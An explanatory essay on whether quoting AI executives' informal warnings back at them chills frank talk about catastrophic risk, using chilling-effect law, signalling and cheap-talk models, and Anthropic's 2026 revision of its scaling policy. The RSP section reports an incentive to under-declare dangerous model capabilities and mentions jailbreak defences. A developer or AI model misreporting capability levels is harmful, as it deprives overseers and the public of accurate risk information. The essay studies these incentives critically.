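# Does holding AI executives to their informal remarks discourage frank talk about catastrophic risk?

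## What it means to hold an executive to a remark, and what a chilling effect is

Several heads of the largest artificial intelligence companies have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Many of these statements are informal remarks, meaning things an executive says in an interview, essay, post or talk, outside any adopted company policy, contract or legal filing. Journalists, campaigners and business rivals keep records of them. To hold an executive to a remark is to quote it later, compare it with what the company has done since, and make the speaker face some consequence for the difference. Some observers think this practice teaches executives to speak guardedly, as a lawyer would. Others think the public learns nothing from a warning that nobody has to answer for.

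### Three statements from 2023

In January 2023, the journalist Connie Loizos interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a few weeks after the company released ChatGPT. A user of the forum LessWrong posted the relevant passages as *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. Altman first said the best case was so good that "you sound like a really crazy person" for describing it. He said the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and he thought it important to say so. A longer extract in the newsletter Smoking Robot shows that he immediately turned to a nearer-term worry, that somebody would misuse a powerful system by accident. He also called for "much much more" work on safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

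Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*, reported the remark for Fortune under a headline that included both halves. People quoting it since then have tended to leave out the good half. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, an opinion piece, quotes "lights out" alongside a line of Altman's from 2015 about AI leading to the end of the world. The 2015 line has also been quoted without its hedges. In the version that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, keeps in its catalogue of executives' statements, Altman began with "I think" and put "sort of" before the verb.

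Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave his best-known estimate in a nearly two-hour episode of Logan Bartlett's podcast dated October 6, 2023 (Cartoon Avatars' *EP 82*, 2023). He said the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" might be 10 to 25 percent. Less than three weeks later, the conservative site NewsBusters reported the remark in *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023), under a headline giving AI a one-in-four chance of destroying humans. The headline used only the top of Amodei's range and replaced catastrophe with extinction, though the article quotes his original words a few lines down. Amodei himself later settled on the higher figure. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) quotes him putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

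On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the third statement, a single sentence urging the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority," along with dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The list under the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with the heads at that time of two smaller companies, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. The organizers noted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leader of Meta had signed.

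The organizers wrote that they wanted a joint statement because people found it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and the statement would let each signer see how many others shared the worry. So they believed that something was already discouraging candor, meaning the willingness to say what one believes, specifically enough to inform the listener, even when it hurts. This was in the spring of 2023, before executives had made most of the remarks now on file.

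The statement left out detail so that more people would agree to it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Fortune that with a longer text "people might object to small details." Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, thought the lack of detail attracted signers such as Altman and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, because it committed them to no action that could limit their options later. Altman had declined to sign an earlier open letter that did request a specific action, a six-month pause in building more powerful systems.

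### Warnings, forecasts, intentions and pledges

Meyer's complaint depends on a distinction that people often blur when they argue about these remarks. A warning is a statement that something bad can happen. "Lights out for all of us" is a warning, and so is the extinction statement, which also calls for attention. Altman gave no probability or date, so later events could contradict little of what he said.

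A forecast adds a number or a date, which makes it more useful to the listener but only slightly easier to check. The absence of a catastrophe would not prove Amodei's estimate wrong, since he thought that outcome more likely. Judging a forecaster's accuracy takes many forecasts, and civilizational catastrophes are too rare for that. Some forecasts also carry a condition. Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote then that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment." Quoting the prediction without the condition changes the forecast. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which carries Christiano's statement, describes researchers as speaking "a probabilistic dialect" that is foreign to most people. The NewsBusters headline is a fair example of how forecasts change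 when they are restated for a general audience.

A statement of intent describes the speaker's plan. The Future of Life Institute's catalogue includes one from 2023, in which Altman wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were "existential." A speaker who later drops a plan for a good reason has not lied, provided the plan was real when he described it.

A pledge takes that freedom away because it commits the speaker to do something, and failing to do it breaks their word. It is the only one of the four kinds of remark that speakers can break by their conduct, and none of the three statements from 2023 is a pledge.

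Real sentences are not always so easy to classify. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote in a public update that "obviously, no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to align and control them robustly. Grammatically, this is a rule for everyone. Most readers probably assumed that OpenAI meant to follow it, and they would call it a broken promise if the company deployed such a system without that control. A lawyer would reply that OpenAI wrote "should," not "will." Both readings are reasonable, and much of the argument over holding executives to their words is about sentences like this one.

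A warning can be used against the speaker even if it contains no promise. Critics can say that the speaker called the technology dangerous and built it anyway. Within a week of the extinction statement, IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) described the signers as leaders "developing the very technology they're cautioning against." The Capital Brief piece makes the same point and adds that "nobody held a gun to their heads."

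This charge depends on the assumption that a person who believed the warning would stop, so an executive who carries on either did not mean it or is reckless. An executive may reject that assumption because he thinks others would build the technology anyway, and with less care. That defense may be self-serving or wrong, but it does answer the claim that warning and building contradict each other. A critic who ignores it is treating the warning as a pledge ("if I thought this, I would not build it") that the speaker never made.

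A warning is better treated as evidence of what the speaker knew than as a promise the speaker never made. A commenter under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* quotes Altman as saying in the 2023 interview that he could see the accidental misuse case "clearly" and that it was "super bad". If OpenAI later neglected that danger, he could not claim that nobody had thought of it.

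### What a speaker can be made to pay

The easiest sanction to impose is public criticism. It includes opinion pieces like Capital Brief's and quarrels between executives, such as what Fortune (2025) called a "war of words" between Amodei and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia. Political retaliation occurs when an official who dislikes what an executive said uses public power against the company, through contracts, investigations or hostile rules. Customers, investors or suppliers can stop dealing with the company. A court or regulator can impose legal liability, typically because a statement misled people who were entitled to rely on it.

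These sanctions do not all punish the same thing. Legal liability usually requires a falsehood or a broken obligation, and US securities law has a safe harbor that protects some forecasts from liability if the company meets stated conditions. An angry official can punish a warning the day he hears it, even if the speaker is sincere and the company acts on it faithfully. An executive who goes quiet after that has learned that his message was unwelcome, but not whether people will compare his words with his deeds. His silence is therefore poor evidence that such comparisons discourage frank talk.

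Public criticism is also speech, so a norm against journalists quoting Altman to criticize OpenAI would protect his frankness by discouraging theirs. Not every hesitation to speak publicly is a loss, either. Tebbe (2025), in *The First Amendment of Fear*, points out that anyone who decides to communicate weighs the pros and cons first, and calls this "normal and actually valuable."

### The chilling effect

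Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people withhold or soften useful, lawful speech because they fear a penalty or cannot tell what will draw one. The idea is common in American free-speech law. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026), in *Chill*, found the word in 110 of the 839 Supreme Court cases that mention speech and the First Amendment.

The standard account of chilling effects is *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978). Frederick Schauer, a legal theorist, wrote that "the very essence of a chilling effect is an act of deterrence", but he did not object to all deterrence. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) explains that he separated "benign deterrence" from "invidious" chilling. A penalty for falsehood is meant to deter falsehood, but it has a chilling effect when it also deters valuable speech.

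Schauer argued that people may keep quiet even when what they have to say is true and lawful, because legal systems make mistakes and defending oneself costs money even when one wins. The Supreme Court had reasoned in the same way in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case. The Court held that if critics of officials must guarantee every fact, some will withhold true criticism because they doubt that they can prove it or cannot afford to try, and so will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone."

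Schauer called his theory a branch of decision theory, and a line of algebra captures the core of it. Let *b* be what a speaker personally gains from a true statement, *q* the chance that somebody brings a claim over it, *c* the cost of defending the claim, *e* the chance that the court wrongly finds against the speaker, and *L* the penalty. A speaker who cares only about money stays silent when

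*b* < *q*(*c* + *eL*).

In an invented example, a true statement has a one-in-ten chance of drawing a claim. The claim costs $2 million to defend, and the speaker has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly losing and paying a $50 million penalty. The statement then costs the speaker $700,000 on average. The inequality leaves out the public's gain from hearing the statement, so speakers will first withhold statements that are worth a lot to listeners and little to themselves. An honest estimate of the odds of disaster from someone who sells the product fits that description fairly well. The algebra also shows that a penalty need not chill much speech if those who impose it rarely make mistakes and innocent speakers can clear themselves cheaply. For an executive's informal remarks, the most important mistake is treating a warning or a forecast as a pledge.

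Applying the theory to AI executives stretches it in one respect. The punishments Schauer had in mind were fines, prison, civil liability and the loss of government benefits, and Youn (2013) likewise defines the chilling effect as something that government action causes. Those limits cover legal liability and much political retaliation, but not a hostile column or a lost customer. Others, such as Calvert (2025) in *Fear of Speaking Out Online*, use the term more broadly and include the effects of job loss, ostracism and violence. The broader usage suits a question about what the public gets to hear, because listeners lose the same information whoever frightened the speaker. The remedies don't necessarily carry over, however, since a court can strike down a statute but not a hostile column.

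Penney objects more fundamentally, arguing that experiments have undercut the picture of a speaker calmly weighing risks. People often do not know the law, do not calculate, and respond to legal threats much less than the theory requires. In his view, people who are uncertain conform by saying what they think is expected of them, so a chill shapes speech as well as suppressing it. Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, similarly writes that fearful speakers express themselves less or differently.

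The part about ignorance of the law probably applies less to chief executives, who have lawyers and communications staff to advise them, but the part about conformity may apply more. If Penney is right, a chilled executive may give as many interviews as before but fill them with lawyered speech, which is wording chosen mainly to limit liability or criticism. Such speech tends to be vaguer, more hedged and more repetitive. Counting how often executives mention catastrophe would not reveal this change.

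### The chain of causes

The claim that accountability discourages frank talk combines four claims: that critics treat remarks as pledges, that leaders come to fear this, that they then say less or speak more vaguely, and that the public ends up knowing less as a result. Any one of these can be false even if the others are true.

Critics may be more careful than their reputation suggests. The IT Brew and Capital Brief pieces accuse executives of inconsistency and salesmanship, but neither passage relies on a claim that they broke a promise. Executives may also notice the criticism without minding it much. Amodei's number had been public for nearly two years when he repeated it in 2025, giving the top of the earlier range.

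The third claim is the easiest to get wrong, because speech can be vague for many reasons. The extinction statement was vague from the start, which Hendrycks explained by the need to get hundreds of people to agree. The Future of Life Institute judges that Altman "appears to have tempered his warnings" since 2023, but he could have done so because he is less worried, because the politics have changed, or because he is tired of seeing his warnings quoted. Only the last reason would support the claim. Even when someone clearly holds back, the cause still has to be identified. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, was constrained by his job. Meyer notes that he held back from criticizing any company while Google employed him.

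If executives give fewer warnings, the public loses only the information those warnings would have given it. It is no worse informed if the warnings were mostly advertising. But if they were honest reports from people with access to unreleased systems, the loss could be serious, unless employees, published tests or legal filings supply the same facts.

An executive's claim that he feels chilled does not establish that he has become less frank, because he would enjoy less criticism either way. The Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a challenge to army surveillance of political groups, and refused to accept "allegations of a subjective 'chill'" in place of a specific harm. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky think that rule is far too strict, since self-censorship is itself the injury, and they show that the Court has applied it inconsistently. Their argument is about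 who should be allowed to sue. Finding out whether AI executives have become less candid requires comparing what they said before and after they had reason to fear being quoted, and ruling out other reasons for any change.

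## The view that treating remarks as pledges discourages frank warnings

When the head of an AI company tells an interviewer that he puts the odds of catastrophe at one in ten, legislators, customers and engineers elsewhere learn something, but he isn't compensated for informing them. He gets an alarming headline, a complaint from an investor, and the prospect of having the remark quoted back to him in two years. By Schauer's reasoning, a modest penalty can then be enough to stop him from talking.

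An invented example shows how modest. Suppose frankness is worth 2 units to the speaker, perhaps because it earns him influence over policy, and a "broken pledge" costs him 10. Half of all forecasts fail. If listeners treat a share *q* of forecasts as pledges, his expected cost is

½ × *q* × 10 = 5*q*.

He goes quiet once *q* passes 0.4. Listeners could read well over half of all forecasts correctly and still silence him.

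The failure rate matters as much as *q*. A speaker whose forecasts fail one time in ten faces an expected penalty of *q*, which can never exceed 1, so he keeps talking however badly people misread him. If three forecasts in four fail, he stops once *q* reaches about 0.27. Amodei is in roughly that position by his own estimate. He puts the chance of disaster at 25 percent, which leaves a 75 percent chance that no disaster comes and a hostile listener calls the warning false. The penalty therefore discourages uncertain warnings most, including early ones, when there is still time to act on them.

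He could also make the forecast vaguer instead of dropping it. Suppose a vague version is worth only 1 to him, but events contradict it one time in ten. He expects 1 − *q* from vagueness and 2 − 5*q* from frankness, so he switches to the vague version once *q* passes 0.25. The public then no longer gets his numbers, though he never needs to fall silent.

All of this takes *q* for granted, and nobody has measured it.

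### Rivals, customers and changes of mind

Critics can quote only what someone has said, and no leader of Meta signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023, so nobody can hold it against Meta. If speaking frankly puts a company at a disadvantage to rivals that stay silent, its leader may reasonably decide to say as little as they do.

Frank warnings could drive away customers and attract regulators. A bank choosing between two similar AI models may not want to explain why it bought the one whose maker puts the chance of mass death at one in ten, and a regulator may start with the company that has described the danger most vividly. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with Anthropic's history. Amodei's estimate has been public since 2023, and the company has since grown large enough to prepare to sell shares to the public. It might have grown faster had he kept quiet, but some buyers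 may also take a warning as a sign that the product is powerful.

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker argued that Amodei's warnings had fed the American backlash against AI, particularly against data centers, and that he should try to be a more positive advocate for his industry. Amodei disagreed, replying that his writing gave risks and benefits roughly equal space and that the backlash came mainly from people's distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry, according to Сизов (2026), in *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»*, a report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

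Leaders also need room to change their minds. New evidence might lead an honest forecaster to cut his risk estimate from 25 percent to 5, or to abandon a plan he had sincerely described. A critic who treats the earlier statement as a pledge will think the forecaster has broken his word. A leader who expects that reaction can protect himself by never being specific or, arguably worse, by sticking to an estimate he no longer believes.

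### An honest adviser who fears looking biased

Listeners can discourage an honest speaker by drawing sensible conclusions about her from what she says, even if they never accuse her of anything. In *Political Correctness*, the economist Stephen Morris (2001) worked out how this happens. His opening example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. She knows that if she says so, people will think she is more likely to be racist.

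Morris's model is a game between an adviser and a decision maker. The world is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1. In the AI case, state 1 would mean that the technology is dangerous. The adviser sees a private signal of the state, which is correct with probability γ, between one half and one. The decision maker thinks there is a probability λ that she is "good," meaning that she wants what he wants. Otherwise she is "bad" and wants him to act as if the state were 1, whatever the truth. A bad AI executive might exaggerate danger to make the product sound powerful or to bring in rules that burden smaller rivals.

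The adviser announces 0 or 1. The decision maker then chooses an action equal to the probability he now assigns to state 1. Afterwards he learns the true state and revises his opinion of the adviser. They then play a second round with a new state and signal.

Morris solves the game backward. In the last round nobody has a reputation left to protect, so the good adviser reports her signal truthfully and the bad one always says 1. On hearing 1, the decision maker raises his probability of state 1 to

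(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ).

When γ is 0.75, that comes to 58 percent if he thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, and 70 percent if he is 90 percent sure she is good. An adviser who wants people to heed her later warnings therefore has to protect her reputation now, even if she cares only about good decisions.

In the first round this concern discourages truthful advice. Bad advisers say 1 more often than good ones, so saying 1 lowers an adviser's standing. Suppose again that γ is three quarters, the odds are even, and the bad adviser always says 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an adviser is good falls from 50 percent to 43 if she says 1 and turns out to be right, and to 20 if she turns out to be wrong. If she says 0, it rises to 100 percent either way, because only a good adviser ever says 0. Morris proves that saying 1 lowers the speaker's standing, right or wrong,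 in every equilibrium where the messages carry any information.

A good adviser whose signal is 1 must therefore choose between a better decision now and more influence later. Morris proves that if the future matters enough to her, the decision maker learns nothing in the first round. As good advisers say 0 more often, 0 becomes less informative and anyone who says 1 looks worse, until the decision maker has no reason to pay attention to either message.

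With the numbers above, and a bad adviser who gives both rounds equal weight, the good adviser stays fully truthful unless the second decision matters to her about twelve times as much as the first. Morris remarks that reputation is sure to destroy information only when the current decision is relatively unimportant. This makes the model harder to apply to warnings of human extinction, where the current decision is very important. The model fits better when an executive also wants a good reputation to help sales or the share price, and its first-round results hold whatever the reason for wanting one.

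A bigger difficulty is that many people suspect AI executives of playing danger down so that they can keep selling. With those listeners, a warning improves the speaker's reputation and reassurance damages it. Morris also considers listeners who suspect bias in both directions. If advisers can send only two messages, the honest adviser can tell the truth again. With a finer range of messages, he expects advisers to cluster in the middle, much like lawyered speech. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, show that concern for reputation can even lead unbiased experts to take the unpopular position on purpose.

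The model also depends on the adviser having only a judgment to offer. Morris notes that if she could prove afterwards what signal she had seen, concern for her reputation could keep her honest. A published test result is therefore safer to report than a hunch about the odds of disaster. Morris also does not conclude that listeners should stop judging advisers. Under scrutiny, biased advisers may exaggerate less, and listeners learn whom to trust. Those gains may or may not outweigh the lost candor, depending on the values assumed in the model.

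### Judging the choice instead of the result

People also want to look competent. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Andrea Prat (2005) studied an agent who chooses 0 or 1 and succeeds if the choice matches the state of the world. Neither the agent nor his employer knows whether he is able, and he cares only about how able the employer will think he is. Prat asked whether the employer does better seeing both the choice and its result, or only the result.

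In his worked example, half of all agents are able, and the two states, 0 and 1, are equally likely. A less able agent's private signal is no better than a coin toss. An able agent always recognizes state 1, but when the state is 0, an able agent's signal is also a coin toss. A signal of 1 is therefore evidence that the agent is able. Of the agents who receive a 1, 60 percent are able, compared with a third of those who receive a 0.

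Suppose the employer sees both the choice and the result, and expects agents to follow their signals. If an agent chose 1, the employer thinks the chance that he is able is two thirds if he was right and one half if he was wrong. If he chose 0, the chance is one half if he was right and zero if he was wrong. Whichever choice is right, choosing 1 looks at least as good as choosing 0, and it looks better when 1 is right. Agents whose signal is 0 therefore choose 1 as well, so everybody succeeds half the time and the employer learns nothing about anyone's ability. If the employer sees only results, agents can impress him only by succeeding, so they follow their signals and succeed five times in eight.

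Applied to executives, Prat's model treats the position a leader takes in public as the visible choice. It predicts that leaders will say whatever people expect a capable leader to say, which could be a warning as easily as a reassurance. The model therefore gives a reason to expect leaders to say similar things, but not to expect them to stay silent.

In Prat's model, seeing an agent's choice does harm only when one signal is much better evidence of ability than the other, so he does not recommend secrecy in general. If able agents in his example recognized state 0 at least three quarters of the time, the employer could watch their choices without harm and would learn more about them. He also shows that an employer can safely see more of the choice when results come to light more reliably, since "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure." Catastrophe forecasts are close to the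 worst case because their results may not be known for decades, so listeners have little to judge except the words.

Prat connects his result to *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Watergate case, in which the Supreme Court wrote that "those who expect public dissemination of their remarks may well temper candor." The Court was defending the privacy of advice to a president. Prat likewise proposes that the employer commit to not looking. Nobody can make that commitment about an interview, so his argument applies much better to a company's internal safety debates than to its chief executive's podcast appearances. Economists have since tested his model on transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings.

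Neither model contains a pledge. The adviser and the agent suffer because of what listeners infer about them, not because anyone accuses them of breaking their word. Listeners would draw the same inferences even if they never confused a forecast with a promise. Morris and Prat therefore support the broad claim that judging people by what they say can deprive the listener of information, but they don't specifically support the claim that misreading forecasts as pledges causes the loss.

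### Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing a pledge

The nearest case in AI involves a commitment that a company did make. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a written policy on managing catastrophic risk first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

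*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains the company's reasoning for revising its policy. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers might take the lead. It also argued that the old policy had created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Withholding that declaration could have given outsiders a misleading picture of the risk.

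Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, described this incentive in a blog post on the day of the release. He wrote that there was enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that its safeguards would be strong enough. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable call, so his account is evidence of the temptation but not that the company concealed a danger. He was also defending a change that he had spent a year promoting.

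He argued more broadly that binding commitments work badly in a field that changes this fast. A company has to write the commitment before it knows which measures will matter, and may later have to do something that does little for safety and delays more useful work. His main example was protecting Anthropic's models from theft by state-backed hackers. He saw no way to achieve that in the time available without something close to a pause, possibly lasting years. He had always expected the RSP to go through major revisions, and it frustrated him that many people saw any loosening as dishonorable regardless of its merits. He thought that attitude makes people afraid to admit mistakes. He did accept that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably committed itself.

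Karnofsky thought some public targets were useful. He credited the old policy with making Anthropic much better at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help in areas such as biological weapons. That target was demanding but achievable. In May 2025 the company switched on the stricter protections tied to that target, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. So the old policy did lead Anthropic to admit something inconvenient when it could manage the consequences. The incentive to hide a result became serious when crossing the next threshold might have stopped the company's work.

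Under Version 3.0, Anthropic undertakes to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "no hard commitments." Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it "better to be honest about constraints" than to keep commitments a company will not follow. They still regret losing the pause, which would have been a credible signal of danger. Other critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. If the reports are candid, Anthropic will have told the public more after promising less, though it still decides what to redact.

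All of this concerns a written policy, so it is weak evidence about interviews. Anthropic itself had called the RSP "a public commitment," so the people who held the company to it had not mistaken a forecast for a pledge. An escape clause allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them, but the company had done little to correct the impression that the pledge was firm. The penalties are also very different, since declaring that a threshold had been reached could have halted Anthropic's main business under its own rules, while a careless remark on a podcast usually leads to a hostile article.

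The general mechanism carries over to informal remarks. An executive who admits in an interview that his newest model frightens him will be asked why he is still selling it, which gives him a small reason not to admit it. The history of the RSP doesn't show how often such a reason keeps executives from speaking frankly.

### Who makes the argument about remarks

The journalists VandeHei and Allen (2026) state this view most directly in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for Axios, where they write that "candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation." They explain that product liability depends on whether a danger was foreseeable and whether the company knew of it, and punitive damages on whether it sold the product anyway. The companies that warn most honestly therefore create the most evidence against themselves, and VandeHei and Allen expect in-house lawyers to push hard for blander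 language. They also give the opposing view, that a company could cite its frequent warnings as a sign that it took the danger seriously.

The prediction that lawyers will discourage frank warnings doesn't depend on whether critics treat remarks as pledges. In the scenario, the plaintiff uses a warning to show what the company knew. The warning would be just as useful in court if every critic stopped reading forecasts as promises, so the lawyers would give the same advice.

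No head of a leading AI company appears to have said publicly that he holds back warnings because people treat his remarks as pledges. Altman had a good opportunity to say so when an interviewer put his "lights out" remark to him in TIME's *The Leadership Brief*, but he did not object to hearing it again. He replied that the risks would be unmanageable "if we don't talk very frankly about how badly it could go wrong." The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because an executive who announced that he was withholding his real estimate of the risk would probably cause more alarm than the estimate itself.

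People who ask AI leaders to speak more carefully usually give reasons other than the risk of remarks being treated as pledges. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, urged the industry to tone down its rhetoric in April 2026, when its leaders were facing personal attacks (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*, Fortune). In Washington, even officials who favor AI reportedly wish its founders would stop dwelling on catastrophe (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). Senator Bernie Moreno complained in a letter to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary," not about a broken promise.

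A remark by Altman shows how frankness can hurt a speaker even when nobody treats the remark as a pledge. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Altman said the world would have to accept some "bad things" done with AI in return for its benefits, but should not accept catastrophic risks. Within three weeks, Representative Ro Khanna cited the first half to Curi without the exception, took it as a sign of Altman's values, and added that billionaires cannot be trusted to keep people safe. An executive who saw this might well stop discussing trade-offs in public.

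Amodei has faced as much of this criticism as anyone, and he has not taken that course. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him in September as saying "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. That statement is about as easy to hold him to as any an executive could make.

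## The view that words are informative only when speakers answer for them

Amodei's statement about a 14-day wait is more useful than a promise to be careful would have been, because people inside Anthropic will know whether the company waited and can complain if it didn't. Those who want executives to answer for their remarks would like more statements of this kind. Every AI company gains from sounding responsible, whether or not it is. If companies face no consequences for falsely claiming to be responsible, listeners have little reason to believe the companies whose claims are true.

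### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker can make it without effort or penalty, even if it is false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard analysis. A sender who knows something the receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender never reveals exactly what he knows, and in effect reports only a range that contains it. The closer their interests are, the more he can convey.

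Their best-known example can be adapted to a company whose carefulness is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants to estimate that number correctly, and the company wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. If people believed any number they heard, a company at 0.3 would claim 0.4, so people can't trust exact numbers. A company can credibly convey only whether it is above or below 0.3. People then estimate 0.65 for a company that says "high" and 0.15 for one that says "low." A company at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it doesn't mind which it says. Every other company does better by reporting its true range.

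If the company wanted the estimate to be only 0.02 too high, it could credibly distinguish five ranges. If it wanted the estimate to be at least 0.25 too high, listeners would learn nothing from what it said. According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, full honesty is possible when the two sides want the same thing, but only "babbling" is possible when their interests are directly opposed.

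So words can carry some information even when nobody answers for them. An executive who expects to die in the same catastrophe as everyone else shares much of the public's interest in accurate warnings about AI in general. He shares much less of that interest when the subject is whether his own company is careful, since he wants people to think it is careful whether or not it is.

### Putting a price on lying

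Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, changed this model only by making the sender worse off when he lies. The loss grows with the distance between what he knows and what he claims, and is multiplied by a number *k*. When *k* is zero, the model is Crawford and Sobel's. The loss could come from a penalty after an audit, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. Critics who record executives' remarks and check them against later conduct are carrying out a rough audit.

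A simplified version, with no upper limit on what a sender can claim, shows the effect. Let *b* be how much too high the sender wants the estimate to be. Suppose he loses the square of the amount by which the estimate misses his target, plus *k* times the square of his exaggeration. Listeners know all this and subtract the exaggeration they expect. In equilibrium he exaggerates by

*b* / *k*.

With *b* at 0.1 and *k* at 1, every company overstates its carefulness by 0.1. Listeners allow for this, so a company at 0.5 that said "0.5" would lose out by being taken for a 0.4. Doubling the penalty halves the overstatement, and listeners still aren't fooled. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts whose firms also do underwriting for the companies they rate. Their recommendations tend to run high, so a sober one would sound like a warning not to buy.

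Kartik's full model has a highest possible claim, which makes the penalty for lying matter more. The most careful companies cannot exaggerate beyond that claim, so they make the same one as somewhat less careful companies, and listeners cannot tell them apart. When the penalty is small, many companies make the highest claim. As it grows, companies come close to telling the truth. The most careful companies therefore gain most from penalties, because otherwise they sound the same as less careful ones.

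Kartik also considers senders who can be vague or silent without penalty. If the penalty for lying is heavy enough, they reveal nearly all their information, even when their interests are far from the listeners'. Listeners assume the worst of anyone who won't be specific, so any sender whose news is better than that has a reason to share it. If the same were true of AI executives, lawyered speech would be self-defeating. But listeners can assume the worst only if they can rule out innocent reasons for vagueness, and an executive may have several, including real uncertainty.

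In this model, the sender's penalty depends on the gap between what he says and what he knows. Critics of an AI company usually can't see that gap. They see a forecast and then an outcome, or a plan and then a change of plan, and have to guess what the speaker believed at the time. The earlier example of a forecaster who falls silent depended on a penalty for being wrong, not a penalty for lying.

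### What a penalty gains and what a chill costs

Suppose half of AI companies are careful and half are careless, and 90 percent of each kind say "we would slow down if it became dangerous." A listener who hears this from a company learns nothing about whether it is careful, because the chance that it is careful is 50 percent both before and after it speaks.

Now suppose that companies which say this and then fail to slow down suffer real harm, perhaps by losing staff or customers. Careless companies expect this harm, so only 30 percent of them still make the statement. Out of 100 companies, 45 careful ones and 15 careless ones now speak. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a speaker is careful is 45 in 60, or 75 percent.

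Careful companies may also be afraid to speak, doubting that critics will agree with them about when the technology "became dangerous" or that anyone will listen to their reasons. If only 60 percent of careful companies still speak, the speakers are 30 careful companies and 15 careless ones. The chance that a speaker is careful falls to 67 percent. The public hears the statement from 45 companies instead of 60, and all 15 missing statements would have been sincere.

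| | No penalty | Penalty deters only the careless | Penalty also chills the careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful companies that make the statement | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Careless companies that make it | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| All companies that make it | 90% | 60% | 45% |
| Chance that a speaker is careful | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| Chance that a silent company is careful | 50% | 12.5% | 36% |
| Companies a listener classifies correctly | 50% | 80% | 65% |

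In the last row, a listener assumes that every company that speaks is careful and every silent one is careless. Without a penalty, she does no better than a coin toss. A penalty that deters only careless companies raises her score by 30 points. If it also deters some careful ones, she still scores 15 points higher than with no penalty.

A penalty could deter careful companies more than careless ones, because careful companies may also be more scrupulous about their words, while careless ones can tolerate a few bad headlines. If only 20 percent of careful companies and 30 percent of careless ones still made the statement, a company that made it would probably be careless. The case for penalties therefore depends on critics being accurate enough to deter insincere companies more than sincere ones.

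The argument for making executives answer for their words is also much stronger for reassurances and promises than for estimates of catastrophic risk. "We would slow down" flatters the speaker and is useful to listeners mainly as a clue to what sort of company they are dealing with. A warning also contains information about the risk itself. If a quarter of sincere warnings disappear, listeners lose that information, even if they can trust the remaining speakers more. A warning that frightens customers also hurts the company even if nobody later holds the speaker to it.

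### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

People also make decisions based on what leaders tell them. An engineer who joins a company because its founder says it will hold back cannot recover the years they spent there if it doesn't, even if the founder meant it at the time. The longest-running dispute of this kind in AI is over whether Anthropic's leaders promised not to "push the frontier," meaning not to speed up the race by releasing models more capable than those of its rivals.

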